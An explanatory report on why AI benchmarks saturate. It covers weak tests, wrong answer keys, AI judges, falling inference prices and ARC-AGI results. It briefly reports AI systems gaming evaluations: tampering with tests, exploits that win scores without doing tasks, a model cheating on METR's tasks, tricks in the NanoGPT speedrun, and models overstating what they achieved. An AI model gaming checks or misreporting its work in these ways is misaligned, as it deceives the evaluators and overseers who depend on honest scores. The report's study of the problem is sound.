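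Programs that pass the tests on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because the easy problems get solved first. The paper describes Llama 3.1 8B with a simplified model in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. In this model, Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests and the second passes, the second is correct only 58% of the time, because the problem is probably hard. If the third attempt is the first to pass, it is correct 42% of the time. Unlimited attempts raise the share of problems solved correctly from 56% with one attempt to 72%, and the other 28% end with a wrong program that passed.

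The experiment used old models and short problems, and it tested only fresh attempts, while today's agents revise their work and write extra tests. But weak tests are still common in newer benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the fault human reviewers named most often in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete repairs pass. A review by AI agents under human supervision found this fault in 4.1% of tasks.

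Extra attempts keep helping when the solver can see its true score, as agents usually can on RE-Bench, because the solver doesn't risk choosing an answer that only looks good.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

False acceptances raise scores, so they make a benchmark easier to saturate. If the tests accept incomplete repairs, models can reach 100% while many of the bugs remain.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. METR hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and they reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these repairs, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

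The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, without knowing which repairs came from people and which from models. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so their own verdicts were far from consistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their repairs than when the tests did. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Becker and colleagues explain in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the study's title says "many" rather than "most" because of the adjustment.

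Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. METR found similar results when it counted any repair that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the gap.

The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable repairs, because they had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. Human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do much better. METR also found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best available when released.

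An average score can also be close to 100% while a model remains too unreliable for someone who needs it to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time across groups of four closely related questions. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right 89% of the time.

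### Exploiting the tests

A wrong answer may pass by accident, but a model can also learn to produce wrong answers that pass. Suppose one of eight training attempts solves a task and another gets the same reward by tampering with the tests. Training makes both kinds of attempt more likely by the same amount. If the same trick works on many tasks, while each correct solution works on only one, the trick will get more reward overall.

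The rate of false acceptance therefore depends on which wrong answers the checker sees. A checker that passes 0.1% of ordinary wrong answers may pass nearly all of those that a model has learned to tailor to the checker's flaws.

Cheating kept METR from settling on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated audit of 13 benchmarks shows that tests beyond METR's can be cheated too. In the audit, an AI agent looked for weaknesses in the scoring and wrote 45 working exploits that get inflated or perfect scores without doing the tasks. The audit doesn't show that developers' published scores came from such exploits.

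Evaluators can fix a weakness once they know about it, but new models may find others. For example, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

### Wrong keys and unfair tests

Checkers also reject right answers, which lowers the highest score a model can reach. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* divides faulty questions into those that are ambiguous, those with a wrong answer key and those with faulty grading, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the expected answer is "4".

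FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, had experts check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that 29% of them, give or take about four percentage points, had official answers that directly conflicted with published research. In some of these cases, the published research could be wrong instead of the official answer. But if the estimate is right and all the disputed official answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 71% on this set.

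The way the exam was made probably contributed to this. Epoch AI notes that nearly 1,000 experts competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and the organisers wanted questions that leading models failed. Models are very likely to fail a question with a wrong key, because a correct answer gets marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. After the organisers throw out every question that models get right, 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones are left, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

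The refined version, HLE-Diamond, keeps 1,000 questions, down from 2,500. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests. An AI model compares each answer with the key, which should avoid most grading errors caused by formatting but can't correct a wrong key.

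Even professional mathematicians wrote many faulty questions for FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had fatal errors, no model could have legitimately scored more than 62% on the old tier 4. GPT-6 Astra could score 98% only because Epoch AI had repaired the benchmark first.

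In programming, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the tests required details that were not in the instructions. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, while supervised AI agents put the number at 200. The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

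The best models already score 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be the ceiling if no broken task could be passed. If 30% of tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs. On others, a model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the original code in training. A benchmark's score can therefore include both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, without showing how many there are of each. The broken tasks may also be one reason extra tokens added so little on SWE-Bench Pro.

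Estimates of these errors have sometimes been much too low. Epoch AI was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured programming ability. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has since withdrawn that recommendation.

AI is making audits cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that inspects tasks one by one for missing instructions, hidden dependencies on other software and inadequate grading. Epoch AI has started publishing reviews of benchmarks' quality. As models approach a benchmark's ceiling, their failures also become more useful for finding errors in the benchmark. If several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is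 worth rechecking.

### Tasks without a good checker

For many tasks, such as writing a good essay, it is hard to find any good checker. A research proposal may look promising for years before anyone discovers it leads nowhere. The effect of a school reform on adult earnings takes decades to appear, and faster computers can't shorten the wait.

Some people expect AI to make much slower progress on such tasks, because developers can't train a model on rewards they can't calculate. Many developers use a second AI model as the judge, but the blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that this is circular when checking is about as hard as solving. Its example is finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Checking an answer means opening the file, finding the table and reading the number, which is the whole task. If one model can't be trusted to do that,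 it isn't clear why another should be.

The argument is weaker if the checker has information that the solver lacked, or if the solver has to show its work. In the PDF example, the model could give the page and position of each number. A person could then confirm in a few seconds that the number is there, although checking that it comes from the right table might take longer. A rubric written by experts also makes checking easier, because the judge only has to look for the points on it.

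Benchmark makers already rely on rubrics. Three of the nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' current index use them and make up 35% of the overall score. One is FrontierCode, which has models change open-source software. It combines test programs with an AI judge that follows a rubric, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. This combination is closer to what METR's maintainers did than running tests alone, though the judge may not apply the same standards.

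The best evidence that AI judges are improving comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often AI models detect errors in papers that evaluate government policies. They listed the kinds of error such a paper can contain, from false claims about data to faulty statistics. Early reasoning models found about 30% of errors. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July one model found 99%.

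Suppose half of all papers are sound, the other half have one error each, and the checker never raises a false alarm. If the checker misses one error in six, it will pass one faulty paper for every six sound ones, so about 86% of the papers it passes will be sound. If it catches 99% of errors, that share rises to about 99%.

Real papers are harder to check. The 99% is for papers with a single error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models detected a smaller share when a paper had several. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable for deciding when a person should take over. The benchmark covers only errors on its list. A paper can pass every check and still address a question that didn't need answering, so the result is little evidence of whether AI can judge which research is worth doing.

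Progress on such tasks can also be hard to see. Suppose an experiment works only if the researcher gets 14 separate things right. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time will succeed in about 4% of attempts. At 95% it will succeed in about half, and at 99% in 87%. Someone who looked only at finished experiments would see almost no successes at first and then a sudden jump.

An informal test showed this pattern. Twelve models released over about three years each made three attempts to reproduce an early AI-safety experiment, and the tester counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The task also looks more checkable now, because the earliest attempts contained little to grade. This was one task, though, and it is much easier to judge whether a program meets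 a list of requirements than whether a research idea is good.

Some evidence also supports the view that benchmarks of open-ended work are hard to saturate. In October 2026, Epoch AI released InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research and development. Its short answer was "not yet", according to Stewart, and Epoch AI subtitled its article on the subject "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If models overstate what they have achieved, their own verdicts are a poor substitute for an outside check. On HealthBench, which uses an AI judge and physicians' rubrics, extra tokens barely raised scores, but noise in the judging may partly explain this.

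Rubrics and AI judges are likely to bring much more research and professional work within reach, because much of it can be checked in parts. It is less clear that they can replace the final judgment of whether the work as a whole was worth doing. Training a model against a judge also trains it to persuade that judge, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it will handle answers written to please it. For outcomes that take decades, the best available checker is a forecast, and nobody can measure its accuracy until the outcomes are known.

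### What "verifiably correct" has to mean

If "verifiably correct" means only that a program can quickly mark an answer as right, the argument for saturation may well succeed, but it would show only that models will learn to produce answers that pass. False acceptances make this easier, and if the program rejects some right answers, that only lowers the maximum score that models have to reach.

Concluding that AI will also be able to do the tasks requires a much stricter meaning of "can be checked". The checker has to accept right answers and, even on the hardest tasks, pass wrong ones far less often than the model finds right ones. This must stay true after the model has made millions of attempts or trained against the checker. The checker also has to test what people want done. Wei's condition of low noise covers part of this, but a checker can track quality closely on ordinary answers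 and still fail on answers that a model has optimised to pass.

Formal proofs come closest to a perfect check, because Lean almost never accepts an invalid one, however many attempts a model makes. But errors can enter when the problem is translated into Lean. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 formal statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. The new ones are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch AI warns that its reviewers aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a statement is accidentally easier than the original problem, Lean will accept a valid proof of it even though the model hasn't solved the original problem.

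Most popular benchmarks are further from the strict standard than this. An exam with a correct answer key comes fairly close if the key stays secret and the answers are hard to guess. A software benchmark comes fairly close only if its tests cover everything a fix is supposed to do, and the audits of SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified found that the tests often don't.

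## How fast the price of a given result falls

Even with a checker that people can trust, finding an answer that passes may cost more than anyone will pay. But AI keeps getting cheaper, so a result that is too expensive today may fit the same budget in a few years. If the result costs C now, the budget is B and the price falls g-fold a year, the wait in years is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

The price of a result takes about 2.7 years to fall from $1,000 to $1 if it drops 13-fold a year, and 4.3 years if it drops fivefold. Falling from $1 million to $1 takes only twice as long, although the starting price is a thousand times as high.

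The formula works only if someone can already get the result for C and the price of that result keeps falling at the same rate.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks over three years. The price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA's science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, so it was unclear whether they would last.

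Those were prices per token, which can mislead because a reasoning model may charge little per token but use far more of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, for April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

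where t is time in years. At a constant score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

The cost of a given result on GPQA fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME-style mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the interval is so wide that it includes no decline at all.

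*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. According to a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA for about $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004.

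That drop is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and seven- to tenfold on games. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, for scores that models had only just reached, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

This slowdown matters most for very expensive results. Suppose the yearly fall in price slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there. A $1,000 result would take about 2.7 years to fall to $1, the same as at a constant 13-fold a year. A $1 million result would take 7.1 years, compared with 5.4 at the constant rate.

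*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, based on 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. It didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall | Years from $1,000 to $1 |
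|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | tokens from a model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 1.0 to 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Roodman and Bye | reaching a given score | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Zhu | tokens at equal capability, across models on sale | 1.7-fold | 13.5 |

The gap is partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while the other estimates concentrate on the cheapest ways to reach a score. But when Zhu looked only at the cheapest listing among capable models, the price per token still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. Newer models may also need fewer tokens per answer, which the price per token doesn't reflect. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but that data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and can't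 be used to test the 13-fold figure.

For benchmark saturation, the relevant price is the cost of reaching a given score, so a fall of five- to 13-fold a year is the better range for question-and-answer tests. Nobody has a reliable estimate for long agentic tasks. In Zhu's data, existing models' prices fell by only about 7% a year, and almost all the improvement came from new models that were more capable at a similar price. Someone who can't afford a result today is therefore mostly waiting for a new model rather than for existing models to get cheaper.

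### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also examined why costs fell. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it. Providers therefore can't charge much more than it costs to run, and its price should mostly reflect the technology. The price of reaching a given score with open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold a year on the AIME-style problems.

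Hardware costs for a given performance fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the annual rate at which open models' prices fall by this factor gives the part due to better algorithms, a factor of about three. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open models gives the effect of competition, a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA and 2.5 on AIME.

The split is rough, because "algorithms" covers everything left over, including better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Competition is the least dependable of the three, since companies can't cut their profit margins forever. One reader of the Roodman and Bye article pointed out that AI companies have been losing investors' money, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in price. If only hardware and algorithms lowered the price, by 4.6-fold a year, it would take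 about 4.5 years to fall from $1,000 to $1.

Better models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models at a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token.

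The same article gives reasons why the decline might slow. Models below some size may not work well as agents, however well they are distilled from larger ones. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model may therefore saturate a benchmark before it can replace a more expensive one in real work.

### Why record scores keep getting more expensive

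The cost of reaching any given score falls, but the cost of reaching the best available score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the current top-scoring model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

This spending accounts for some of the progress in scores. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding cost constant slowed progress by only about 15% to 20%.

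The philosopher Toby Ord raises the same issue for agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointing out that METR's graph of time horizons leaves out the cost of the work. If the tasks agents can do get three times longer each year and their costs also triple, AI stays as competitive with people as it was. If costs grow faster than that, some of the apparent progress comes from spending more. Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks o3 could manage, it cost $350 per hour of human work, more than a person would charge.

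A reply to Ord found no upward trend in the cost of successive models relative to people. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence that higher spending isn't the main reason time horizons are growing, although individual models become very expensive near their limits.

Epoch AI adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so his comparison misses how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper in other models. If the first AI to copy a complicated web tool costs $50,000 per copy, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $500 in two years. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI.

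### Larger tasks and more spending per task

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research illustrates the difference between larger tasks and inference scaling with a graph of budget against task length, both on logarithmic scales. The line for human workers is straight, because a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. The curve for an AI system starts roughly parallel to that line at a lower cost, then flattens. Greenblatt made up the data to show the shape he expects.

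He suggests that when answers are easy to check, doubling the task length might take eight times as much compute in the flatter part of the curve. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI system costs 5% as much on tasks of up to eight hours:

| Task length for a person | Person's cost | AI's cost | AI's cost as a share of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
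| 16 hours | $1,600 | $320 | 20% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $2,560 | 80% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $20,480 | 320% |

For tasks that take between one and eight hours, the AI's cost rises only because the tasks get longer. Beyond eight hours, it also rises as a share of the human cost, and somewhere past 32 hours, hiring a person becomes cheaper.

Suppose a new model stays at 5% on tasks of up to 32 hours. The price of the 32-hour task drops from $2,560 to $160, while the one-hour task still costs $5. This would help explain why prices fall fastest for results that have only just become possible. On GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

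Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do larger tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was an exception, and probably depended partly on spending much more on compute relative to the human cost.

The tasks in a fixed benchmark can't get larger, so the rising cost of record GPQA scores must come from spending more per question. At 30 cents a question, that is still far less than an expert would charge.

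### When a person is cheaper

Beyond an agent's expenditure horizon, hiring a person is more cost-effective than running the agent. An agent that never becomes less cost-effective than a person has no such horizon. In July 2026, METR estimated the horizons of several agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind each improvement. It concluded that speeding up training by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

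METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. The budget covered tokens and computing time for experiments, and each agent could use 32 graphics processors at once.

All six models seemed to make progress, but training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that look faster by luck. When METR reran the agents' solutions more than 40 times each, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 had one of about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, within a range of $0 to $3,300 for all six models.

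The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks, such as stopping training the moment the model first reached the target. The horizons don't account for this, so they overstate the agents' abilities.

Making these agents cheaper would hardly change the result. If an agent finds a 1% improvement and then gets stuck, its horizon is the $2,500 a person needs to match that improvement, whether the agent spent $2,000 or $200. Running the agent again may not help either, because it may find the same improvement. To raise its horizon much, an agent has to find improvements it currently misses.

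The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work, which METR knows only roughly. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR counted the agents' computing costs but left out the contributors', which were modest, and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. Both omissions make human work look cheaper than it is.

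The study covers only one problem and agents working alone, and its starting point already included some AI-made improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and stronger models have come out since. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 uses 26% less compute than its predecessor for similar results. That saving alone would change the horizon little, but better ideas could change it a lot.

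### Which tasks a budget only delays

If a model can already solve a task at a high price, a budget limit usually delays saturation instead of preventing it. The delay should be a few years at most for exam questions, short programming problems and proofs, as long as prices keep falling about as fast as they have.

On FrontierMath Erdős, the time needed to reach the budget depends heavily on whether C includes failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive proof cost $1,384. If prices fell fivefold a year, it would fit the benchmark's $300 budget in about 11 months. With failed attempts included, the cost was about $44,000 per problem solved. That would take 3.1 years to fall to $300 at the same rate, or 1.9 years if prices fell 13-fold a year.

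The 63 problems that Astra failed to solve have no price yet, so the formula can't predict when solving them will become affordable. Cheaper attempts will eventually make a solution affordable if Astra has a small chance of solving the problem, but if it has no chance, only a better model or harness will help.

The formula also fails where the cost comes from a fixed procedure that better models don't shorten. With published methods, factoring a 2,048-bit number would cost about $9 quadrillion. If hardware costs fell 30% a year, it would take more than 60 years to bring that down to $1 million. Unless someone finds a better method, a budget limit of that size would prevent saturation for decades.

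Research and engineering tasks often fall between these cases, because tokens are only part of the cost. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If a $1,000 task includes $800 of experiments, it would still cost $800 if tokens were free. At the hardware rate, that $800 would take almost 19 years to fall to $1. Agents could shorten that time by choosing experiments better, but physical trials and human review may hardly get cheaper.

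A benchmark can fall out of use before a cheaper model matches an expensive result on it. In the invented example of Swift and Deep, Deep came within two points of the ceiling at $100 per task. A model that could do the same for $1 would arrive 1.8 years later if the price fell 13-fold each year, and 2.9 years later if it fell fivefold. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so evaluators may have moved on to a harder test by then, and nobody would record the cheaper model's score.

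## ARC-AGI scored with and without a spending limit

ARC-AGI is one of the few benchmarks for which low-cost results are recorded. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests commercial models on generous budgets and holds a yearly contest with a limit of less than a dollar per puzzle. Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of how long a budget limit can delay saturation.

### From puzzles to games

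In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from version 1, released in 2019. They need about 300 seconds for one from version 2, released in March 2025, because its rules take more steps to work out.

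The example pairs give the solver a partial checker, since any rule that fails on them must be wrong. The solver can therefore raise its score by making more attempts. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. He scored 43% on version 1 for $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

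### Why efficiency counts

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, a program that finds a puzzle's rule by trying a million others is less intelligent than a person who sees it after a minute, even if both solve the puzzle. The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

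ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task. This cost is only a rough measure of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it leaves out what a system learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the moves a player needs.

### Scores and costs on versions 1 and 2

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on version 1 of ARC-AGI with two budgets. The model scored 75.7% at an estimated $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. At the same rate, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, so the score rose by an average of about five points for each tenfold increase in spending. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold.

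| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2024 | o3 preview, smaller budget | 1 | 75.7% | about $20 |
| Dec. 2024 | o3 preview, larger budget | 1 | 87.5% | about $3,400 |
| Sept. 2025 | Eric Pang's program search | 2 | 26.0% | $4 |
| Sept. 2025 | Jeremy Berman's evolutionary search | 2 | 29.4% | $30 |
| Nov. 2025 | contest winner | 2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
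| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 2 | 54% | about $30 |
| Feb. 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 84.6% | about $14 |
| Nov. 2026 | contest winner | 2 | 91.25% | $0.42 at most |

In late 2025, a score could depend heavily on the budget. The company Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30 (ARC Prize, 2025). Without a budget limit, scores on version 2 then quickly approached the ceiling. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

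ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. That is ARC-AGI's colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or named the benchmark. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions that pass, millions of times over. This is the training loop behind Wei's law. It works here even though the test puzzles are secret, because they resemble the public ones.

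### The contest with a 42-cent limit

The contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the target at 85% within Kaggle's limits.

In 2025, the winning score was 24%, while commercial models and harnesses with larger budgets reached 37.6% and 54%. A year later, four teams passed 85%, according to the December 4 results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a score EconoTimes also reports in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

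Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on the open leaderboard in February 2026. ARC Prize stopped accepting contest entries on November 2, so an entry under the spending limit reached about the same score less than nine months later.

The lag differed at other scores. Pang's system reached 26% about two months before the 2025 contest closed with a best score of 24%. At 90%, the lag was probably three months or more. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for that model on July 24, but describes this as competitive with earlier leaders, so another model may have passed 90% sooner. These lags are rough because a contest team can reach a score well before the deadline.

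If prices had fallen 13-fold a year, the general rate Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of a $14 result would have taken about 16 months to fall to 42 cents. The contest's entries reached that price in just over half the time, but they are a different product. They are built for one kind of puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think is a general model that can also answer questions about law or write software.

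Training makes the comparison even less equal. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, generated artificial puzzles and used them to train a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained it further on the examples in the test puzzles. The $50 limit covers computing during the contest run but not earlier work, so a team could spend a million dollars on preparation and still submit a "42-cent" solution.

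The test sets also differ. Commercial models are tested on a semi-private set through their makers' servers, where the puzzles could leak. Contest entries run offline on a separate private set. The 91.25% is therefore less likely to be inflated by leaks than the commercial models' scores, but a gap of a few points between the two settings doesn't mean much.

For about a year, the spending limit made version 2 useful again for comparing systems, because teams with small models were still far from the maximum score while the commercial leaders approached it. Then the limited version began to saturate too. Contestants must publish their methods, so each year's entrants can build on the previous year's work. For example, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined the 2025 winner with their own program and raised its score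 on the contest leaderboard to 31.53%.

### A limit on moves

Version 3 has a budget of another kind, because its score depends on how many moves the AI makes. For each level that the AI completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and ARC Prize then stops the attempt to save money. A cap keeps one unusually fast level from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last one is worth five times as much as the first.

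This rule gives weak players lower scores than a simple count of completed levels would. Suppose a model completes only the first of five levels in every game and makes twice as many moves as people do. It has completed 20% of the levels, but its score is 25% of one-fifteenth, or about 1.7%. Models that scored below 1% in March 2026 could therefore still have completed some levels.

The same rule makes 100% hard for people to reach. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, which means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100%.

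In one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

A limit on moves also leaves thinking unlimited. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as moves, so a model can use more tokens to make fewer moves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a small simulator for each game and searched for plans there, so failed plans used computing time but no moves.

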